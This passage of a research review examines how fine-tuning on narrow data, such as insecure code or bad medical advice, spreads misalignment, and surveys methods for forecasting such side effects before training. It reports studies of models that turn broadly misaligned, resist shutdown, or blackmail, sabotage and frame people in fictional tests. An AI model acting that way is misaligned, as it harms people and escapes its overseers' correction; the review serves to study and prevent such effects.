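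The size of the weight change each solution needs can affect which one training finds first. Suppose the broad and narrow solutions both reduce the loss by 1.2, but the broad one needs a weight change of length 2 and the narrow one a change of length 3. The broad solution then reduces the loss by 0.6 per unit of change and the narrow one by 0.4, so training that follows the steepest route will tend to find the broad solution first.

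Kaczér and colleagues provide independent evidence that a narrow solution exists. While fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, they added benign data equal to 5% of the harmful data. They chose examples to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than an aligned model did, and left out refusals. The misaligned models used to choose these examples had never been trained on the dataset under test. The table shows the resulting misalignment rates.

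| Harmful data | Unrelated questions, no benign data | Unrelated questions, benign data added | Training field, no benign data | Training field, benign data added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.3% | 51.6% | 52.8% |
| Legal | 25.3% | 0.8% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| Medical | 19.8% | 1.5% | 51.7% | 52.4% |
| Security | 26.3% | 1.3% | 16.8% | 18.2% |

The models learned the narrow behaviour as well as before, but most of the spillover disappeared. This suggests that the two can be separated, which Nadaf's experiment had left open because removing the persona directions prevented both.

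But each figure comes from a single training run. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* reports that studies disagree about whether adding benign data works, and attributes much of the disagreement to the length of the test prompts. Some misalignment might also remain hidden until a prompt resembles the training data, as it did in GPT-4.1 after training on teaching requests.

Changing how fast a model learns does not seem to lead it to the narrow rule. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, using 29 schedules for varying the size of the training steps. They looked for pairs of runs in which the one with the lower training loss was also much better aligned. On 320 questions about harmful behaviour, the largest such difference was 1.5 points out of 100. Loss correlated with alignment at 0.84, meaning that models that fitted the bad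 advice better tended to be less aligned. On just 24 questions, the largest difference was 16 points, so a small test could easily suggest an exception to this pattern.

If the broad rule spreads because it is easy to learn, a value association could still be part of the reason it is easy. A task close to a general direction for harm may need only a small broad change. But the association does not measure how hard the narrow rule is to learn. In the legal advice experiment, adding benign data reduced spillover from 25.3% to 0.8%, but it would not have changed any score computed from the harmful answers alone.

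Researchers could test this account against persona selection by comparing datasets whose answers imply malice equally strongly but whose narrow rules differ in how hard they are to learn. If the change spreads most where the narrow rule is hardest to learn, persona selection cannot be the whole explanation.

### Resemblance between prompts

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li and colleagues argue that ordinary learning from data explains much of the effect. A model applies what it has learned to prompts that it represents in a similar way to the training prompts. They measure the difference as

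distance = 1 − cos(activation of the test prompt, mean activation of the training prompts)

using the original model. A prompt with a cosine of 0.9 therefore has a distance of 0.1. This is the measure that correlated with harm after fine-tuning at −0.73. The same distances barely predicted how harmful the original models' answers were, with a correlation of −0.07, so the pattern comes from the training.

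The −0.73 overstates how well the method works for a single prompt. Li and colleagues sorted prompts by distance and averaged the harm scores in groups of up to 20, which removes much of the variation between prompts. They also reported the result from the best layer, though many other layers showed the same pattern. For the three advice datasets, but not for insecure code, prompts close to the training data also tended to be more open-ended, which gives a model more room to answer harmfully.

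Distance also cannot explain why one dataset causes misalignment and another does not. A dataset of good medical advice and a dataset of bad medical advice can answer the same questions, so every test prompt is equally far from both, but only the bad advice causes much misalignment.

Li and colleagues also use distance to argue against the idea that the model adopts an evil persona. In four models, they compared training on insecure code with an instruction to be evil and with eight examples of evil answers in the prompt. The average correlations between distance and harm were −0.75 for fine-tuning, −0.08 for the instruction and 0.43 for the examples. But the correlations varied widely between models. For the evil instruction, the correlation was −0.66 in OLMo, about the same as for fine-tuning, and 0.69 in Gemma.

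There was also little reason to expect distance from insecure code to matter for models that had only received an evil prompt. The experiment does count against the idea that the model switches completely to one character who is equally evil everywhere. Marks and colleagues make the weaker claim that training produces a range of possible characters and the context influences which one appears. Under this view, misalignment can vary between prompts.

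Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning shifted the activations for training prompts and test prompts in similar ways in three combinations of Qwen model and dataset. The 128 main directions of the shift on training prompts reconstructed the shift on test prompts with an average cosine of about 0.7 to 0.9. Reconstruction was better for test prompts that overlapped more with the training prompts before fine-tuning. At layer 32, this overlap explained 84% of the variation in reconstruction quality, compared with 3% for random directions. At the final layer, it explained only 26%.

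Activations from before fine-tuning also explained 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores between questions. Zhang and colleagues point out that the original model cannot be the only influence, because how misaligned the answers to a given question become also depends on the fine-tuning dataset.

Some of the change could be forgetting, in which fine-tuning overwrites a model's earlier safety training and brings back habits from its initial training. The misaligned models' scores on individual questions correlated with those of the model before any assistant training, but only at about 0.3. Zhang and colleagues also trained models on chemistry answers from a question-and-answer site. Both the most upvoted and the most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and the downvoted ones caused more. Forgetting could explain why the upvoted answers had any effect, but the extra effect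 of the downvoted ones needs another explanation. People wrote all of these answers, so human-written text can cause broad misalignment, which the experiments with web pages had left uncertain.

A value association could therefore be used to predict whether a dataset causes harm, and a prompt's distance from the training data to predict where the harm appears. To test whether resemblance is enough to explain where it appears, researchers could choose test prompts that are equally distant from the training data but only half of which invite the model to express a character. Li and colleagues' account predicts similar misalignment in both halves, while persona selection predicts more in the half that invites a character.

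### Tokens that every conversation shares

A chat model receives every conversation in the same template, which uses special tokens to mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The piggyback hypothesis, proposed in 2026, is that these shared tokens carry the trained behaviour from one domain to another. Training on bad medical advice changes what the model computes at the tokens just before its answer. When someone asks about their marriage, the same tokens appear and can produce the same behaviour.

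Some of Zhang and colleagues' results fit this idea. The overlap between prompts explained 84% of the variation in how well the shifts matched when the researchers used the last token before the answer, but only 25% when they averaged over the whole prompt. In a chat-formatted prompt, that last token is usually part of the template. But its representation also contains information from the rest of the prompt, so the difference does not show that the template carries the behaviour.

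Betley and colleagues' experiment with labelled speakers is equally ambiguous. Insecure code caused far more misalignment when the speaker was labelled "Assistant" than when the speaker was labelled "User_2". The label could act as a shared token that triggers the behaviour, or the model could use it to identify whose character the code reveals.

Li and colleagues found that small changes near the end of a prompt can greatly affect how misaligned a model's answers are. They added one or a few random tokens to the end of the eight standard questions, making 200 versions, and sampled 30 answers to each. The harm scores for different versions of the same question had an average spread of 52 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. The template stayed the same across versions, which suggests that a fixed template cannot be the whole explanation.

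Distance from the training data did not predict these changes, with correlations between −0.06 and −0.12. Li and colleagues did better by fitting a new direction v to the original model's activations. It minimises

mean of [(x − μ) · v − y]² + α|v|²

where x is the activation for a prompt, μ the mean activation of the training data, and y the harm score of the fine-tuned model's answer. Projections onto this direction correlated with the effects of the added tokens at 0.53 to 0.75. But the calculation needs harm scores from the fine-tuned model, so it cannot warn a developer before training.

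If the piggyback hypothesis is right, a strong association between a task and harm would not be enough to predict spillover. The association might determine what kind of behaviour spreads, while the shared tokens determine how far it spreads. Researchers would at least need to measure the association at the template tokens just before the answer.

Researchers could test whether the template tokens carry the misalignment by fine-tuning a model in one template and asking it the same questions in another that it already understands. If the tokens carry it, the misalignment should fall sharply in the new template. If persona selection is the right explanation, the misalignment should persist as long as the model still recognises that the assistant is speaking. Researchers should also check how well the model gives the trained answers in the new template, because a fall in both the misalignment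 and the trained answers would show only that the training as a whole had not transferred.

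## Predicting how training on one value changes others

Testing whether a measurement made before training predicts training's effects requires many trained models and many measured effects. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues published such a test for values. They trained open models on one desirable value at a time, measured how well each trained model followed dozens of others, and checked which measurements of the original model predicted the changes. All the training data showed good behaviour, so the study covers ordinary value training rather than emergent misalignment.

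### A matrix of measured effects

The values come from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how it should behave. Another team had already split the constitution into 211 rules. Liu and colleagues kept the rules that a single reply could clearly follow or break, then removed duplicates, which left 66. Most concern everyday conduct, such as giving honest feedback on creative work, avoiding padding, and fixing only the code a user asked about. The 66 also include refusing to help anyone get around constitutional limits on power.

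The team trained four base models, two from the Olmo 3 family (7 and 32 billion parameters) and two from Qwen 3 (8 and 30 billion), each in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce example answers, and the team used 5,000 synthetic conversations per value. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. The team selected 4,000 pairs per value from public datasets, which had enough pairs for only 49 of the 66 values. The main comparison therefore uses models trained on those 49 values and tested on all 66, giving a 49 by 66 matrix of effects for each of the eight combinations of model and training method.

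Each test is a scenario in which following one value conflicts with following another. In one, a gardener with no time for research demands a plain yes or no on whether to prune roses before a frost. The model can be direct and answer confidently, or be careful and admit that the answer depends on local conditions. After filtering, 11,188 scenarios remained. A judge model scored how well each reply followed a value, and the tested model's adherence to that value is its average score, from 0 to 1, across all scenarios involving the value.

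Let a be a model's adherence to value v₂ before training on value v₁, and a′ its adherence afterwards. The effect is

G(v₁, v₂) = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if adherence rises or stays the same

G(v₁, v₂) = (a′ − a) / a if adherence falls

If adherence rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the effect is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5, so training closed half of the remaining gap to 1. If it falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the effect is −0.3 / 0.6 = −0.5. Using separate formulas for rises and falls keeps the effect between −1 and 1. With the formula for rises alone, a fall from 0.95 to 0.5 would give an effect of −9, and a few such cases could dominate the matrix.

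The score can make small changes look large, since a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 also counts as 0.5. However, in the one matrix where Liu and colleagues compared scoring methods, the simple difference a′ − a ranked the effects in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

Training on one value substantially changed others. In Qwen-3-8B trained with DPO, the average effect on the trained value was 0.33, and the average absolute effect on other values was 0.18, more than half as large. The most negative effect was −0.79, so training on one desirable value removed most of the model's adherence to another.

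### Five ways to represent a value

Liu and colleagues compared five ways of turning a value into a list of numbers.

| Representation | How it is computed |
|---|---|
| Description text | A text-embedding model converts the value's written definition into a vector |
| Behaviour text | The same embedding model converts answers that support and oppose the value, and the researchers average the differences |
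| Weights | The researchers fine-tune one copy of the model on supporting answers and another on opposing answers, then subtract the weights |
| Persona vector | The researchers subtract the model's mean activations on opposing answers from those on supporting answers |
| Gradient | The researchers calculate how a DPO step would push the model's activations, without carrying out the training |

The last four use up to 1,000 supporting and 1,000 opposing answers per value, all written by the model. None uses the data the model will later train on.

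To score a method, the team calculated the cosine similarity between the representations of each trained value and every other value, 3,185 pairs in all. They then computed the rank correlation between these similarities and the measured effects. This correlation would be 1 if more similar pairs always had larger effects, and about 0 if similarity were unrelated to the effects.

The best activation-based methods reached 0.45, while description text reached only 0.05. Persona vectors and gradients did best overall. Behaviour text did much better than description text with the same embedding model, so the main problem is the descriptions. For example, one value is acknowledging uncertainty when information may be outdated, and another is answering well-established questions without hedging. Both descriptions are about certainty, but training on one value could easily weaken the other.

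When Liu and colleagues computed persona vectors from the DPO pairs planned for the training run, the correlation rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant. Gradients computed from those pairs did significantly worse. The team suspects that answers written to support or oppose a value give a clearer contrast than real preference data.

The choice of layer also mattered less than in Cho and colleagues' study of moral and grammatical value. Apart from the final layer in the Qwen models, persona vectors from different layers ranked the pairs in nearly the same order, with a mean correlation above 0.9.

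### What a correlation of 0.45 leaves unexplained

Squaring the rank correlation of 0.45 gives 0.20, so similarity accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the ranking of effects. If similarity and effect size follow a joint normal distribution, a developer using this method would correctly pick the larger of two effects about 65% of the time. Using description text instead would give about 52%, barely better than chance.

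Cosine similarity cannot represent an effect that depends on which of two values is trained, because cos(a, b) always equals cos(b, a). Suppose that training on honesty changes adherence to tact by −0.3, while training on tact changes adherence to honesty by 0.1. Any symmetric measure gives both effects the same score. The best single prediction for both is −0.1, which is off by 0.2 in each case.

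To estimate how much this limitation matters, Liu and colleagues compared each matrix of effects with a symmetric version of itself. The correlation was 0.89, which is the ceiling for any symmetric predictor. Squaring it gives 0.79, so one-way effects account for only about a fifth of the variation. The persona vectors explained 0.20 of the variation, and a better symmetric measure could in principle capture most of what they missed.

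Some values may also be easier to change than others, whatever the training. If almost any fine-tuning makes a model avoid padding more, a forecaster could do fairly well by always predicting a rise for that value. Liu and colleagues do not compare their methods with such a baseline, so it is unclear how much of the 0.45 reflects links between particular pairs of values. They also do not report how often similarity identified the values that would get worse, which a developer would most want to know.

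### Agreement between models and between training methods

The persona vectors gave similar results across models. Liu and colleagues built a table of similarities between all 66 values for each of the eight combinations of model and training method. The average rank correlation between the tables was 0.84, which the researchers take as early evidence that different models share a common space of values.

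The measured training effects agreed less, with an average correlation of 0.76. Matrices from different models trained by the same method correlated at 0.87 to 0.94, but those from different methods correlated at only 0.58 to 0.69, even within a single model. For example, the effects of DPO on Olmo-3-7B correlated at 0.65 with those of supervised fine-tuning on the same model, but at 0.93 with those of DPO on the much larger Olmo-3-32B.

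A developer could therefore forecast side effects by training a small model on each value and measuring how its other values change. This would require dozens of training runs, but on these figures it would be far more accurate than comparing persona vectors. The high agreement comes partly from using the same training examples, scenarios and judge for every model, so it would probably be lower with new data. The gap between training methods may also reflect their data, since DPO used public preference pairs and supervised fine-tuning used synthetic conversations.

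Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained three base models on answers to political and social survey questions, varying how far one demographic group's answers outnumbered another's. On questions covered by the training data, the models became more one-sided than the data. Here too, the sequence of training methods affected this exaggeration more than the choice of model or demographic trait did. The models also shifted on questions they had not been trained on, but by less, and this smaller shift levelled off once one group supplied more than about 70% of the answers.

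### Training on several values at once

Developers train a model on many values together. To test whether similarity is useful in this setting, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen-3-8B on 64 sets of six values. They defined a set's coherence as the average cosine similarity across all 15 pairs of its values' persona vectors.

They then tested how firmly each model kept to its values. The model first answered a scenario normally. In a second version, the researchers inserted a reply that violated the trained values as if the model had written it, then had the user ask for more. A robust model returned to its values. The score counts only scenarios where the model followed the values in the first version, and is the share of those where it also did so in the second.

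More coherent sets produced more robust models, with a correlation of 0.43 when coherence was measured with persona vectors. When coherence was based on written descriptions, the correlation was 0.12, which could be due to chance. With two other measures of robustness, the correlations for persona vectors were 0.58 and 0.62.

The result comes from one model, and with 64 sets the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.43 runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.6. The team also chose sets with unusually high or low coherence, which tends to produce a larger correlation than choosing sets at random. The test doesn't show that coherence causes robustness, because some kinds of value may both be easier to defend under pressure and have similar persona vectors.

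Liu and colleagues also used persona vectors to sort 266 values from real conversations with Claude into four groups, which they call attunement (supporting users' relationships and emotional growth), rigor, stewardship and integrity. Among the 49 trained values, those in the same group had more similar training effects than those grouped together by two existing classifications. But the boundaries between groups depend on the model. The similarities between values correlated at 0.82 between an Olmo and a Qwen model, but the resulting groups agreed at only 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

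### Forecasting the side effects of steering

Researchers can study one-way effects with less compute by steering a model instead of training it. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering a model towards one behaviour changes others. It tested 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness, empathy and detecting harmful intent, in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. Steering reliably changed the intended behaviour for 47 to 52 of the 67, depending on the model. For each of these, the team generated answers at five steering strengths, and a judge model scored every answer for all 67 behaviours. The team measured the effect on each behaviour as the slope of its score against steering strength.

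Steering towards one behaviour significantly changed about 22 others on average in Gemma-3-4B and about 32 in the two larger models. A single pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, explained about 64% of the variation in all three models.

Many effects also depended on which behaviour was steered. Among pairs where each behaviour significantly affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects of opposite sign. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Cosine similarity between steering directions explained at most 19% of the variation in effects, and the best adjusted version explained 23%. Similarity to a refusal direction, which some researchers use as a safety check, did not reliably predict how steering would affect refusals.

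Ong and colleagues' own forecast uses two different vectors for each behaviour. The steering direction vᵢ is what researchers add to the model to produce behaviour i. The probe rⱼ detects behaviour j at a later layer. A matrix W, fitted to ordinary text from the unsteered model, estimates how a change at the earlier layer will look by the time it reaches the later one. The predicted effect of steering i on j is

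predicted effect = (W vᵢ) · rⱼ

Because steering directions and probes differ, the two effects within a pair can differ too. Suppose that W leaves vectors unchanged and that behaviours A and B have these vectors:

| | Steering direction | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| B | (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) |

Steering towards A changes B by (1, 0) · (0.6, 0.8) = 0.6. Steering towards B changes A by (0, 1) · (0.8, −0.6) = −0.6. The steering directions are at right angles, so predicting from their cosine of 0 would give no effect either way.

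Ong and colleagues tested the formula by predicting the effects of each steered behaviour without using any of that behaviour's measured effects. The table gives the average rank correlation between predicted and measured effects.

| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between steering directions | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Steering direction and probe, without W | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
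| Full formula | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Copying the measured effects of the most similar behaviour | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The formula predicts better than cosine similarity, but copying the measured effects of a similar behaviour works better still. Copying is possible only if someone has already measured the other behaviours' effects, much as a developer might first measure training effects in a small model. Comparing written descriptions of the behaviours gave correlations of only 0.07 to 0.10, close to the 0.05 that Liu and colleagues found for training.

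The formula was most useful for predicting whether a behaviour would increase or decrease. Among the 10% of pairs with the largest predicted effects, it got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It was less useful for predicting which effects would be large, where ranking behaviours by how much they usually changed under steering worked better, because the affected behaviour alone explained 34% to 49% of the variation in effect size. This makes the missing baseline in the study of value training more of a concern.

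The probes seem to limit the formula's accuracy more than W does. When the team steered the model and applied the probes to the real change in activations, the correlations were 0.33, 0.45 and 0.34, hardly better than with the estimated change. The team had left out behaviours that the probes detected poorly, so these figures describe the easier cases. The judge's scores are another weakness, because although a second judge model agreed closely with the first, a human rater, one of the researchers, met the team's standard for agreement on only 4 of 15 behaviours.

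The results do not transfer directly to fine-tuning because researchers do not know in advance how it will change a model's activations. To forecast how a training set will change the model's values, they would first have to estimate its effect on activations from the data.

### Side effects of desirable values

Studies of individual values show the kinds of side effects such forecasts would need to predict. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher told a model to rewrite existing answers in a warmer tone without changing any factual details. The instructions were to express empathy, validate the user's feelings and write as if to a trusted friend. Models fine-tuned on the warmer answers nevertheless made more mistakes on general-knowledge and medical questions, became more sycophantic and were more likely to promote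 conspiracy theories.

Some of the sycophancy may follow fairly directly from training on answers that validate feelings. The factual errors are a clearer case of spillover, because the rewriting was not meant to introduce any. One possible explanation is that people who are being warm in ordinary text often avoid correcting each other, so a model has learned to associate warmth with agreement.

In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on one value changes others, using 15 values and eight open models. They trained each model with DPO on answers that expressed one value, then had it write about 212 political topics. Related values tended to appear together. For example, models trained for creativity also expressed innovation, and models trained for justice also expressed fairness. Some of these values are near-synonyms,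 so the pattern may partly reflect how the labelling model applied similar labels.

Models trained for empathy, honesty or respect for the law refused harmful requests more often, and models trained for violence or deception refused them less often. Training for creativity lowered refusals more than training for either violence or deception. Training on any of the values, including privacy and legality, made the models use more empathetic and validating language. Scores on general-knowledge and mathematics tests hardly changed.

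Training may not have caused most of these effects. When Arora and colleagues tested refusals and validating language, they also instructed the models to express the trained value. In the assistant version of OLMo-2, training alone raised the average frequency of the target value from 2.7% to 3.9%, the instruction alone raised it to 53.8%, and both together raised it to 56.4%. Comparing each trained model with an untrained model given the same instruction would show how much the training added.

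### How far good values spread

The effects of training on good behaviour can also spread too little. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional tests in which Claude could reach a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well. The average rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%.

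They then generated new answers to the same kind of scenario, using instructions that encouraged the model to discuss its ethics and values. Training on these answers without the instructions lowered the rate to about 3%. The assistant behaved well in both datasets, so the difference came from how it explained its choice.

Training on scenarios like the tests was still a narrow fix, as it did not reduce misconduct in separate audits. Training worked better with a dataset less like the tests, in which users describe their own ethical dilemmas and the assistant gives careful advice. Training on 3 million tokens of this data matched the best result from about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the resulting model also did better in an automated audit of many kinds of misconduct. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude revised the advice to fit its constitution,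 the rate of misconduct rose from about 1% to 19%.

These results challenge forecasts based on values alone. A persona vector for "declining to blackmail people" would be the same whichever dataset a developer used to teach that value, but the datasets differed greatly in how far the good behaviour spread. Liu and colleagues found that the training pairs added little to their forecasts, but they did not compare datasets that teach the same value in different ways.

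Kutasov and colleagues also trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs. Training on a large set of these reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and in their experiments such gains lasted through later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less lasting effects from midtraining, an extra stage between a model's initial training and its training as an assistant. Documents about misaligned AIs made a model behave worse in situations like those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear once the model was trained to reason. In realistic chat and agent tests, documents about aligned AIs did not give clearly better results than documents about misaligned AIs. A forecast that is accurate just after value training could therefore be wrong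 about the model that a company releases.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to predict how training will affect its models' alignment. The interpretability team's current research includes basic work on how models generalise.

Improvements sometimes spread well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods for ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in long conversations designed to expose bad behaviour, and in models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents optimised for several safety benchmarks at once, which may have favoured methods with broader effects than training on a single kind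 of test would have.

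## Forecasting spillover from a training set

A developer about to fine-tune a model usually has a dataset rather than a named value, and wants to know what training on that dataset will change. The simplest way to forecast this is to read the data or have another model read it. Measuring activations takes more work and requires access to the model's weights, so it is worthwhile only if it gives better forecasts.

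### How well people and models predict side effects

Soligo and colleagues note in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* that experts failed to predict emergent misalignment in a preregistered survey, one whose design the researchers fixed in advance. This one failure doesn't show how often experts are wrong, and anyone who has since read about the effect would probably expect it.

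In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) tested many more cases by asking 25 machine-learning researchers to predict the effects of datasets. Each of the 64 datasets held about 150 questions and answers and made a small model more likely to show a target behaviour. The eight targets included resisting shutdown, encouraging drunk driving and writing as if in the 19th century. Participants saw ten examples from a dataset, could open the rest, and then chose one of the eight behaviours. Four people failed an attention check, which left 21 participants and 168 guesses. The median guess took 2.6 minutes.

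After the study, Ye and colleagues found that many of the datasets caused more than one of the eight behaviours. They fine-tuned the small model twice more on each dataset, and counted a guess as correct if it named the target or any behaviour that appeared in both new models. Under this rule, an average dataset had about four correct answers out of eight, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The researchers were right 63% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 86%.

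The original plan was stricter and accepted only the target behaviour. Chance is then 12.5%, the researchers scored 21% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57%.

Under the lenient rule, a forecaster can score well by repeating a common answer. Of the 64 datasets, 43 made the model resist shutdown, so a forecaster who gave that answer every time without reading the datasets would have scored at least 67%, more than the researchers did. GPT-5.6 Sol benefited from this. It missed the target in 82 of its 192 trials, answered "resisting shutdown" in 64 of those, and got credit for 44. The strict score better measures whether a forecaster can tell datasets apart, and on that score GPT-5.6 Sol was far ahead of the researchers.

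The 57% partly reflects how Ye and colleagues chose the datasets. Three OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had already guessed the target of every dataset in a larger collection. The study took equal numbers of datasets that none, one, two and all three of them had got right. The average strict accuracy of the three models on this sample therefore had to be

(0 + 1/3 + 2/3 + 1) / 4 = 50%

Neither the people's scores nor the models' scores estimate accuracy on ordinary training data, but the gap between them is still informative because both groups judged the same datasets. People and models found the same datasets hard. Under the lenient rule, people scored 24 points above chance on datasets that all three models had identified and 5 points above chance on those that all three had missed.

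A more realistic test did not offer eight options, because developers do not have a list that is certain to include the right answer. Claude Opus 4.8 read each of the 6,575 datasets in the full collection and named up to four likely effects in its own words. A judge found a full match with the target for 19% of the datasets, a partial match for 37%, and no match at all for another 19%.

Randomness in training also limits how accurate any forecast can be. When Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the small model again on 540 datasets from a later version of the collection, only 66% of the datasets produced their target behaviour strongly enough to pass the same test. The effects that failed to reappear tended to be weak.

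### Projecting training data onto a persona vector

The most direct way to use a model's internals is to check whether the training answers lie further along a persona vector than the model's own answers do. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, restate the formula from the 2025 paper that introduced persona vectors:

projection difference = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here v is the persona vector, x a training prompt, y the training answer, y′ the untrained model's answer, and a the activation. Suppose v represents evil. If a training answer that recommends poisoning a neighbour's dog has a projection of 3 and the model's own answer has a projection of 0.5, the difference is 2.5, so training on this example should push the model towards evil. A factual summary of a murder trial might also have a projection of 3, but the model's own summary would have about the same projection,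 so the difference would be close to 0.

Averaging these differences gives a score for the whole dataset. The score uses everything in the training answers, while the cosine in the toy calculation of spillover uses only the task feature. It still doesn't show how far training will move the model.

A faster version, the vector filter, uses only v · a(x, y), so the model doesn't have to write its own answers. The filter would flag the murder trial as well as the poisoning advice. For 1,000 examples, Kowal and colleagues measured 57 seconds for the vector filter and 142 seconds for the projection difference.

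### Tracing a trait to individual examples

Projection shows whether an example resembles a trait, but not how training on it would change the model's weights. Influence functions estimate this. They approximate how some measure of the model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more. The usual measure is the loss on one test answer, which tends to pick out examples that share its wording. Kowal and colleagues instead use the projection onto a persona vector, and call the result Concept Influence:

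influence of example z = −∇f(x) · H⁻¹∇L(z)

Here f(x) is the projection on a test prompt x, L(z) is the loss on the training example z, and ∇ is the gradient, which measures how each quantity changes as the weights change. The Hessian matrix H describes how sharply the loss curves. For a model with only two weights, if H is the identity matrix, ∇f(x) is (1, 0) and ∇L(z) is (−0.5, 2), the influence is 0.5, so giving the example more weight in training would increase the projection. Kowal and colleagues show that the projection difference is a rough approximation of this formula that ignores the curvature and the way examples interact through the weights.

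To compare the methods, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets, each half sound and half flawed. The flawed halves contained objectionable opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. The researchers ranked the examples by each method, removed the highest-ranked ones and trained again. Concept Influence was the best at finding examples whose removal made the model less evil. It also found unusually harmful examples. Training on all the insecure-code data gave an evil score of about 1 out of 100, while training on only a small, highly ranked part gave a score about ten times as high.

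The projection methods did nearly as well when the training topic was close to the trait, as with medical advice. They were much less reliable on the mathematics data, where the vector filter sometimes found none of the harmful examples. This is a serious weakness for forecasting spillover, because developers most need forecasts when the training data do not resemble the behaviour they cause. Projections had failed similarly on Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' false facts.

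Concept Influence is more robust, but it computes its gradients in a model already trained on the data, so it explains a change after the fact, while projection needs only the original model. Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples, not counting the time to compute the inverse of H. In these experiments, both methods ranked examples within datasets that the team already knew to be flawed, and neither forecast a misalignment rate.

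The vector filter also worked on real data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned the base model Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a public set of conversations written by volunteers. Training on the full set raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of examples that the filter ranked safest produced scores of 67 and 0.8. These evil scores are all very low on a 100-point scale, so the experiment is better evidence that filtering can preserve instruction following than that it makes a model much safer.

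### Injecting a dataset into an untrained model

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, proposed in February a method that does forecast rates. They run the untrained model on the training examples and average the last-token activations at each layer, which gives a vector h for that layer. They then ask the untrained model test questions while adding this average to its activations:

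a′ = a + αh

The strength α controls how much of the average they add. The forecast is how often the model shows the behaviour with the average added. The method resembles steering, except that the direction comes from the training set rather than from a trait chosen in advance. Developers still have to choose the test questions, so the method can only forecast behaviours they have thought to ask about.

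Most of the experiments concern preferences. Wang and colleagues used datasets that make a model favour pandas, New York City, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, even though people and language models had removed every example that seemed related to the target. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each target as its favourite.

| Target | Before training | After training | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
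| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |

The forecast had the right direction for three of the four targets and was close for two. For Reagan it missed most of the increase, and for New York City it predicted a rise, but the preference almost disappeared. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the forecast for pandas was 23%, but the rate after training was 63%.

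These forecasts also had an advantage that a developer would not have, because Wang and colleagues reported the best result from strengths (α) between 0 and 8 instead of fixing α in advance. The forecast depends heavily on α. When the average came from four of the Reagan examples, the forecast was 15.6% at a strength of 1, 17.6% at 2 and 0% at 3, where the model's text broke down into repeated nonsense.

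The method did worse at comparing datasets for safety. Before training, Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 40.75% of a set of adversarial prompts.

| Training data | After training | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions, some about safety | 41.85% | 47.25% |
| Ordinary instructions, none about safety | 44.85% | 52.10% |
| Secure code | 47.85% | 45.05% |
| Insecure code | 45.40% | 44.85% |

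All four forecasts correctly predicted an increase, but they ranked both instruction sets as more dangerous than both code sets, when the code sets actually did more damage. A developer who used the forecasts to choose the safest dataset would have picked insecure code, but the ordinary instructions with some safety content did the least damage. The results also cannot show whether the method can predict emergent misalignment, because secure code did more harm than insecure code in this experiment.

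The main advantage of forecasting is that it takes less time than fine-tuning. For the panda data, a forecast took 449 seconds on one GPU for Qwen3-14B, compared with 2,519 seconds for fine-tuning. For Gemma-3-12B, it took 708 seconds, compared with 7,371. Fine-tuning on datasets of this size is still quick enough that many developers would just train the model and test it. The time saved would matter more for larger datasets, or for a developer comparing dozens of datasets.

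### A benchmark for forecasts made before training

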